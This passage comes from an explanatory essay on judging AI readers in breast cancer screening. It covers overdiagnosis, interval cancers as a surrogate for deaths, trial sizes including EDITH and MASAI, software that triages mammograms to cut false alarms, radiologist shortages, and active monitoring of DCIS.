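| Main obstacle to a better trial | Leaving a control group unscreened | Software changes before the results arrive |

In both disputes, many people have treated finding more cancer as proof of doing more good. Surgery to remove a harmless tumour then counts as a success, and the harm to the woman appears in the results late or never.

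In one respect, the evidence on AI readers is weaker than the evidence on mammography was in 2000, because it is mostly counts of cancers, whereas the mammography trials, whatever their flaws, had counted deaths. But the control group in an AI trial gets ordinary double reading, so better evidence can now be gathered more easily, without leaving anyone unscreened.

An opinion on the first dispute does not settle the second. A supporter of mammography can doubt that a more sensitive reader is worth having. Similarly, the American and Canadian task forces recommend or offer mammograms but do not recommend adding ultrasound. A critic who thinks screening does net harm could still welcome software that reduces false alarms for the women who attend.

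### Calls for evidence on outcomes

Many researchers outside the Cochrane dispute want developers to show what AI does for patients. Badal, Lee and Esserman (2023), in *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, use breast screening as a warning. Specialists once treated the number of in situ tumours found as a measure of success, until they learned that many never progressed and that finding more had not brought a matching fall in invasive cancers. Badal and her colleagues want developers to aim for fewer late-stage cancers, interval cancers or deaths, and to make reducing overdiagnosis a goal in itself.

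Goh and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that nobody had shown that detecting cancer with AI improves health. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) reviews 31 studies with more than two million examinations, almost entirely in terms of accuracy and workload. It is fairly positive about AI but says that definitive evidence on safety, especially on interval cancers, is essential. MASAI supplied some of that evidence a month later.

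The same question has come up about software that predicts a woman's future risk from her mammogram. Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the American family doctor Kenny Lin on a $249 test. Lin points out that in trials, drugs for women at high risk have reduced diagnoses of breast cancer but not deaths from it.

This work mainly calls for researchers to measure outcomes. Judging an AI reader by net benefit also requires deciding how much each outcome matters, which is harder to agree on.

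### "The software only replaces a reader"

The simplest argument against holding AI readers to a demanding test is that screening itself has already passed one. If the software reads as well as the person it replaces, the benefits and harms stay the same. The UK government assumed this when it announced the EDITH trial, saying the technology enables one specialist to complete the same screening process "safely and efficiently". Whitaker replied that if the government already knew this, there was no point in a trial.

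The UK government's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence* (2021) had made a more careful distinction. If the software finds about the same types of cancer as current readers, in similar proportions, evidence of accuracy is enough. If it finds a significantly different range of disease, such as more low-grade DCIS, researchers have to assess the benefits and harms of that change, normally by counting interval cancers or following women for longer. The government later replaced this guidance, but the distinction is still right.

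ScreenTrustCAD is the clearest case for the argument, since one radiologist and the software found about as many cancers as two radiologists. MASAI is a clear case against it, because AI-supported reading found many more cancers, especially slow-growing ones. Arbitration can change whether a system supports the argument. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's system alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader. In the later test, most of its advantage disappeared after people arbitrated.

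Two ways of reading mammograms can also detect the same number of cancers even though one finds fewer dangerous tumours and more slow-growing ones. The German study of AI as an extra reader illustrates this risk. Counting the cancers by grade, size and spread to the lymph nodes would reveal the difference, and trials already collect those data.

Screening programmes went through a similar change when they replaced film with digital mammography. *Interval breast cancer characteristics before, during and after the transition* notes that digital images generally raised detection, but two studies found about as many interval cancers as before. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports 2.56 interval cancers per 1,000 screens with film in New South Wales and 2.84 with digital. After adjustment for earlier trends, the rate rose by 0.75 at the changeover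 and then fell by 0.13 a year.

These comparisons are between different periods, so a rise in the risk of cancer could have hidden a benefit. Still, they show that a programme can improve its detection rate without a visible effect on the cancers it misses. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* had suggested that the extra detection might increase overdiagnosis.

### Interval cancers in place of deaths

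Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, considers the interval cancer rate a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. The Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial was strong partly because it did more than count cancers and recalls. If they are right, researchers can judge an AI reader within two or three years.

Women with interval cancers do worse than women with screen-detected cancers. *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers* (Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues, 2020) covers 69,025 Canadian women. Interval cancers made up a quarter of all breast cancers among those who attended screening regularly. They were six times as likely as screen-detected cancers to be grade III, and the women who had them died of breast cancer at 3.5 times the rate.

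Part of that gap is artificial, because overdiagnosis and lead time make the screen-detected group look better. *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women’s Health Initiative Trials* cites studies in which women with interval cancers died about as often as women with breast cancer who had not attended screening. Interval cancers may often be ordinary breast cancers that screening failed to catch early.

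Comparisons of whole programmes support the same conclusion. According to *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark*, a low interval cancer rate in the old randomised trials predicted a later fall in deaths. Copenhagen had fewer interval cancers than Funen in its first three rounds and a larger fall in deaths among screened women. But a high detection rate also predicted fewer deaths in those trials, and few people would accept that as proof that every additional cancer is worth finding.

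Interval cancers are therefore linked to deaths, but a small fall in these cancers can prevent only a few deaths. By Niraula's figures, interval cancers cause about half of the breast cancer deaths among women who attend screening. If AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, as MASAI's result suggests but does not establish, the cancers that cause about 6% of those deaths would be diagnosed earlier, which would prevent only some of the deaths.

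*Breast cancer screening with mammography in women aged 40–49 years*, a Swedish study, assumes that earlier detection prevents between 5% and 30% of such deaths. On that assumption, AI would reduce breast cancer deaths by between 0.3% and 2%. Even if it gave these women the same outlook as women with screen-detected cancer, the reduction would be just under 5%. (Any benefit from finding cancers that would have surfaced after more than two years would be additional.)

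The benefit also depends on age. *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?* (Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues, 1987) reports that in the Two-County trial, interval cancers caused few of the deaths among older women invited to screening. Most of those deaths were among women who had refused it. Among women in their forties the pattern was reversed, and in the second year after a clear screen their interval cancer rate was already nearly 70% of the rate in the control group. A better reader would therefore have more to prevent in the younger group, if the tumours were visible on the earlier images. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* cites a review in which radiologists could see signs of only about 35% of interval cancers on those images.

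*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* compares the effect on a related surrogate, late-stage cancer, with the effect on deaths in 57 randomised trials of screening for various cancers. In the 13 breast trials, the two effects had a correlation of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94), where 1 is a perfect correlation. The International Agency for Research on Cancer also found a close relationship for breast cancer, but its *Q&A Cancer screening metrics* (2024) adds that deaths fell much less than late-stage cancers did. The surrogate can therefore show the direction of an effect but exaggerate its size.

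The number of late-stage cancers per 1,000 women screened tracked deaths, but the percentage of cancers found at a late stage did not. Finding many slow-growing tumours lowers that percentage by enlarging the total, even if just as many women have advanced cancer as before. Reports that AI finds a higher proportion of small tumours have the same weakness.

The interval cancer rate avoids that problem but does not measure overdiagnosis, because it is the same whether a reader finds no harmless tumours or five in every 1,000 women. The 2021 British guidance is right that preventing an interval cancer does not overdiagnose anyone, but the same software can still overdiagnose other women.

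*Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* distinguishes surrogates that could show screening doesn't work from those that could show it does. Interval cancers are better suited to showing that it doesn't. A clear rise in interval cancers would be a good reason to reject an AI reader, but a fall would still have to be weighed against the additional diagnoses.

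### How large a trial of deaths would be

*Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* points out that trials counting deaths take a long time and need many people. The American trial of CT scans for lung cancer needed more than 50,000 people and seven years, even though it was designed to detect a reduction in deaths of about 20% among people at high risk. An AI reader would have a much smaller effect on a rarer cause of death.

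The standard formula for the size of each group is:

women per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk of dying of breast cancer with ordinary reading and p₂ is the risk with AI. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect. If four women in 1,000 die of breast cancer over ten years, about the rate the Canadian evidence review implies for women in their fifties and sixties, a 5% reduction would lower the risk from 0.0040 to 0.0038. The bracket comes to 0.00777 and the squared difference to 0.00000004, so each group needs about 1.5 million women.

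| Outcome | Rate with ordinary reading, per 1,000 women | Change to detect | Women per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from breast cancer over ten years | 4 | 20% fewer | 88,000 |
| Deaths from breast cancer over ten years | 4 | 5% fewer | 1.5 million |
| Deaths from breast cancer over ten years | 4 | 2% fewer | 9.7 million |
| Interval cancers over two years, as in Sweden | 1.76 | 20% fewer | 200,000 |
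| All breast cancers diagnosed over two English rounds | 21 | 1 more per 1,000 | 330,000 |

A trial with three million women, enough to detect a 5% reduction in deaths, is conceivable. Britain screens that many in about a year and a half, and its trial of extending the age range aimed for the same number. But a 2% reduction is more realistic, and detecting it would take almost 20 million women. The ten-year wait is just as serious a problem, because nobody would still be using the product by the time the trial had measured its effect on deaths.

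This is a good argument against requiring proof of fewer deaths, but it does not justify measuring only the detection rate. The last row of the table shows what researchers could measure instead, assuming that English screening finds nine cancers per 1,000 women at each of two rounds, with three interval cancers in between. As with MASAI, an excess of cancers would point to overdiagnosis only if the next round used ordinary double reading for everyone.

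EDITH has about 220,000 women in each group. Combining its two AI groups would give it roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting an excess of one diagnosis per 1,000. It would probably miss a much smaller excess, such as the 0.2 per 1,000 that would result if 15% of MASAI's additional cancers were overdiagnosed. But it could still rule out the largest excesses without any new measurements.

Not every product would need its own large trial. Under the 2021 guidance, a later product could rely partly on a trial of an earlier one if a British comparison of the two on the same women showed that the later product was at least as accurate and found a similar or more dangerous range of cancers. The guidance made an exception for software that interacts closely with its readers, because readers may respond differently to different products.

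### Setting the software to reduce false alarms

A more optimistic argument is that AI could improve screening without finding more cancers. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives and unnecessary follow-up add more to the everyday burden of screening than overdiagnosis does, and they see a role for AI in reducing that burden. The best-developed example is the Whiterabbit.ai software, which Pedemonte and colleagues tested on stored mammograms.

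Most systems use a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity. Whiterabbit.ai's team set theirs low enough that 99% of cancers should score above it. In the simulation, the software read each mammogram before the radiologist and passed everything below the threshold as normal. The team kept the radiologist's original decision for the rest, so the simulation removed any false alarm the radiologist had raised on a mammogram below the threshold.

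| | Washington University, St. Louis | ONsite, US clinics | British image database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms passed without a radiologist | 41.6% | 19.5% | 36.8% |
| Reduction in false alarms | 31.1% | 11.9% | 17.1% |
| Reduction in biopsies of women without cancer | 7.4% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Site also supplied training data | yes | no | yes |

Across all three sites, the software dismissed only two cancers that radiologists had found. The 11.9% is probably a better guide for a new clinic than the headline 31.1%, because ONsite was the only site whose images the team had not used in training. But the software had earlier mammograms to compare for just 4% of ONsite's examinations, against 71% in St. Louis, so a clinic with more earlier mammograms on file might do better than 11.9%.

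At the American rate of about 90 false alarms per 1,000 mammograms, removing 31.1% would spare 28 women a false alarm. At a threshold probability of 2%, that is worth as much as finding 0.6 more cancers per 1,000. Removing 11.9% would spare 11 women and be worth 0.2. The team's non-inferiority margin was a loss of 0.25 cancers per 1,000, so at ONsite's rate a loss within that margin could cancel the gain.

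As with other simulations of triage, the reduction might not occur in live use, and recalls rose in AITIC. A rule-out system that showed radiologists no scores or marks might avoid this, but only a live trial could confirm it.

Announcements can make the reduction sound more general than it is. In *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, O'Hare credits Google's system with fewer false positives. On its own, though, the system correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first human reader, which is about nine more false alarms per 1,000 such women. False positives did fall among women attending for the first time.

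The argument is sound within its limits, and it supports judging AI by net benefit. Rule-out software detects no additional cancers, so it adds no overdiagnosis. It would not meet EDITH's detection target, but sparing thousands of women a false alarm is a clear benefit if hardly any cancers go undetected.

### The shortage of radiologists

Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because radiologists are in short supply. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* reports that Britain is short of 29% of the clinical radiologists it needs, or nearly 2,000 specialists, and that the shortage may reach 39% by 2029. Chae and co-author Michael Yao add that demand is growing as programmes widen their age ranges. Richard Wahl, who also worked on the Whiterabbit.ai study, told Live Science that in some places "you're lucky to find one radiologist" to read the mammograms.

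Delaying AI could do about as much harm as adopting it too soon, so waiting is not automatically the cautious choice. If the difference in interval cancers in MASAI is real and applies to the 2.1 million women Britain screens each year, each year of delay means about 450 interval cancers that AI could have prevented. If 15% of the additional cancers in MASAI were overdiagnosed, adopting the software would lead to about 450 women a year having needless cancer treatment. Both figures are very uncertain, and the first could be zero.

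When EDITH was about to begin recruiting, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that AI would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. An AI reader that raised recalls could make the shortage worse because, as the UK National Screening Committee has pointed out, staff are needed to assess recalled women.

Adoption is also hard to reverse. The 2021 guidance warned that automation might permanently reduce the NHS's capacity to read mammograms, and advised confirming that the software keeps working before moving staff to other tasks. A programme that has lost its second readers can't easily return to double reading, and researchers lose their control group.

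The shortage of radiologists is a good reason to move quickly with uses of AI that save a lot of reading and leave detection and recall nearly unchanged, as replacing one radiologist did in Stockholm. Evidence of accuracy is also closest to sufficient for these uses. The shortage is a poor reason to hurry with AI as an extra reader, because that adds diagnoses and saves no work.

In countries with almost no radiologists, AI would help to create screening rather than change who reads the images, so the comparison is with no screening, as it was for Cochrane. Lång's team planned to begin a trial in Ethiopia in March 2026, using AI to help assess women with bedside ultrasound as part of a screening programme. Her reason is that many women there first see a doctor when their cancer is at a late stage. Badal and colleagues cite advice from the World Health Organization that poorer countries should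 not make organised breast screening a priority, partly because women gain nothing from a diagnosis if the health system cannot treat them.

### Treating fewer of the cancers found

Most of the harm from overdiagnosis comes from treatment. If doctors could safely leave low-risk tumours untreated, overdiagnosis would matter much less. Whitaker would have preferred to spend EDITH's money on using AI to recognise tumours that do not need treatment.

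Several trials have tested active monitoring as an alternative to surgery for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* estimates that between 20% and 40% of untreated cases become invasive within ten years, so most women who have surgery would not have developed invasive cancer in that time without it. The American trial COMET randomly assigned 957 women with low- or intermediate-grade DCIS to surgery or to active monitoring, with mammograms every six months. According to *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025*, 4.2% of the monitored women and 5.9% of those assigned to surgery had an invasive cancer in the same breast within two years. Monitoring met the trial's test for non-inferiority, and most of the monitored women avoided an operation.

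Chance could easily explain the higher number of invasive cancers after surgery, but surgeons also find invasive tumours that the needle biopsy missed. *Ductal carcinoma in situ*, an earlier review, reports that this happens in up to 26% of cases. Some of the monitored women may have an undetected tumour of this kind.

Thorat (2025), in *COMETgazing*, suggests that some of these small invasive cancers may themselves be overdiagnosed, because they grow extremely slowly or disappear. He also considers two years too short. In an earlier trial, half of the DCIS cases that progressed after surgery without further treatment took more than 4.9 years to do so.

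The Japanese trial LORETTA had less encouraging results. It gave women with low-risk DCIS the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen instead of surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that an estimated 9.8% would develop invasive cancer in the same breast within five years (confidence interval 5.2% to 16.1%), above the trial's limit of 7%. Survival remained high, and few of the women needed surgery later. The Dutch-led trial LORD will follow women for ten years, which should make it more informative, but *Can Molecular Biomarkers Help Reduce the Overtreatment of DCIS?* explains that the women now choose their own treatment, so the groups may differ from the start.

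Monitoring could reduce the harm of some AI-detected cancers, but not many of those in MASAI. Of the 76 additional cancers, only nine were low- or intermediate-grade DCIS, the types that COMET included. Another 12 were high-grade DCIS and 53 were invasive, which the monitoring trials do not cover. Monitoring might help more women in a programme like the German one, where more than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, but this depends on the grade of the DCIS.

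Monitoring lowers h, the harm of a needless diagnosis in the extended net benefit formula, but not to zero, because the woman still has the diagnosis and has a mammogram every six months, perhaps for the rest of her life. Most women with DCIS still have surgery, so a programme that adopts AI now should calculate its harms using current treatment.

Developers can also address the problem before diagnosis. The 2021 guidance recommended training software mainly on interval cancers, rather than equally on all tumour types, so that updates would not make it drift towards detecting harmless disease. Badal and her colleagues similarly object to risk-prediction tools that treat DCIS and invasive cancer as the same. Software trained mainly on interval cancers would find fewer cancers than it could, and some of those it missed would eventually prove dangerous.
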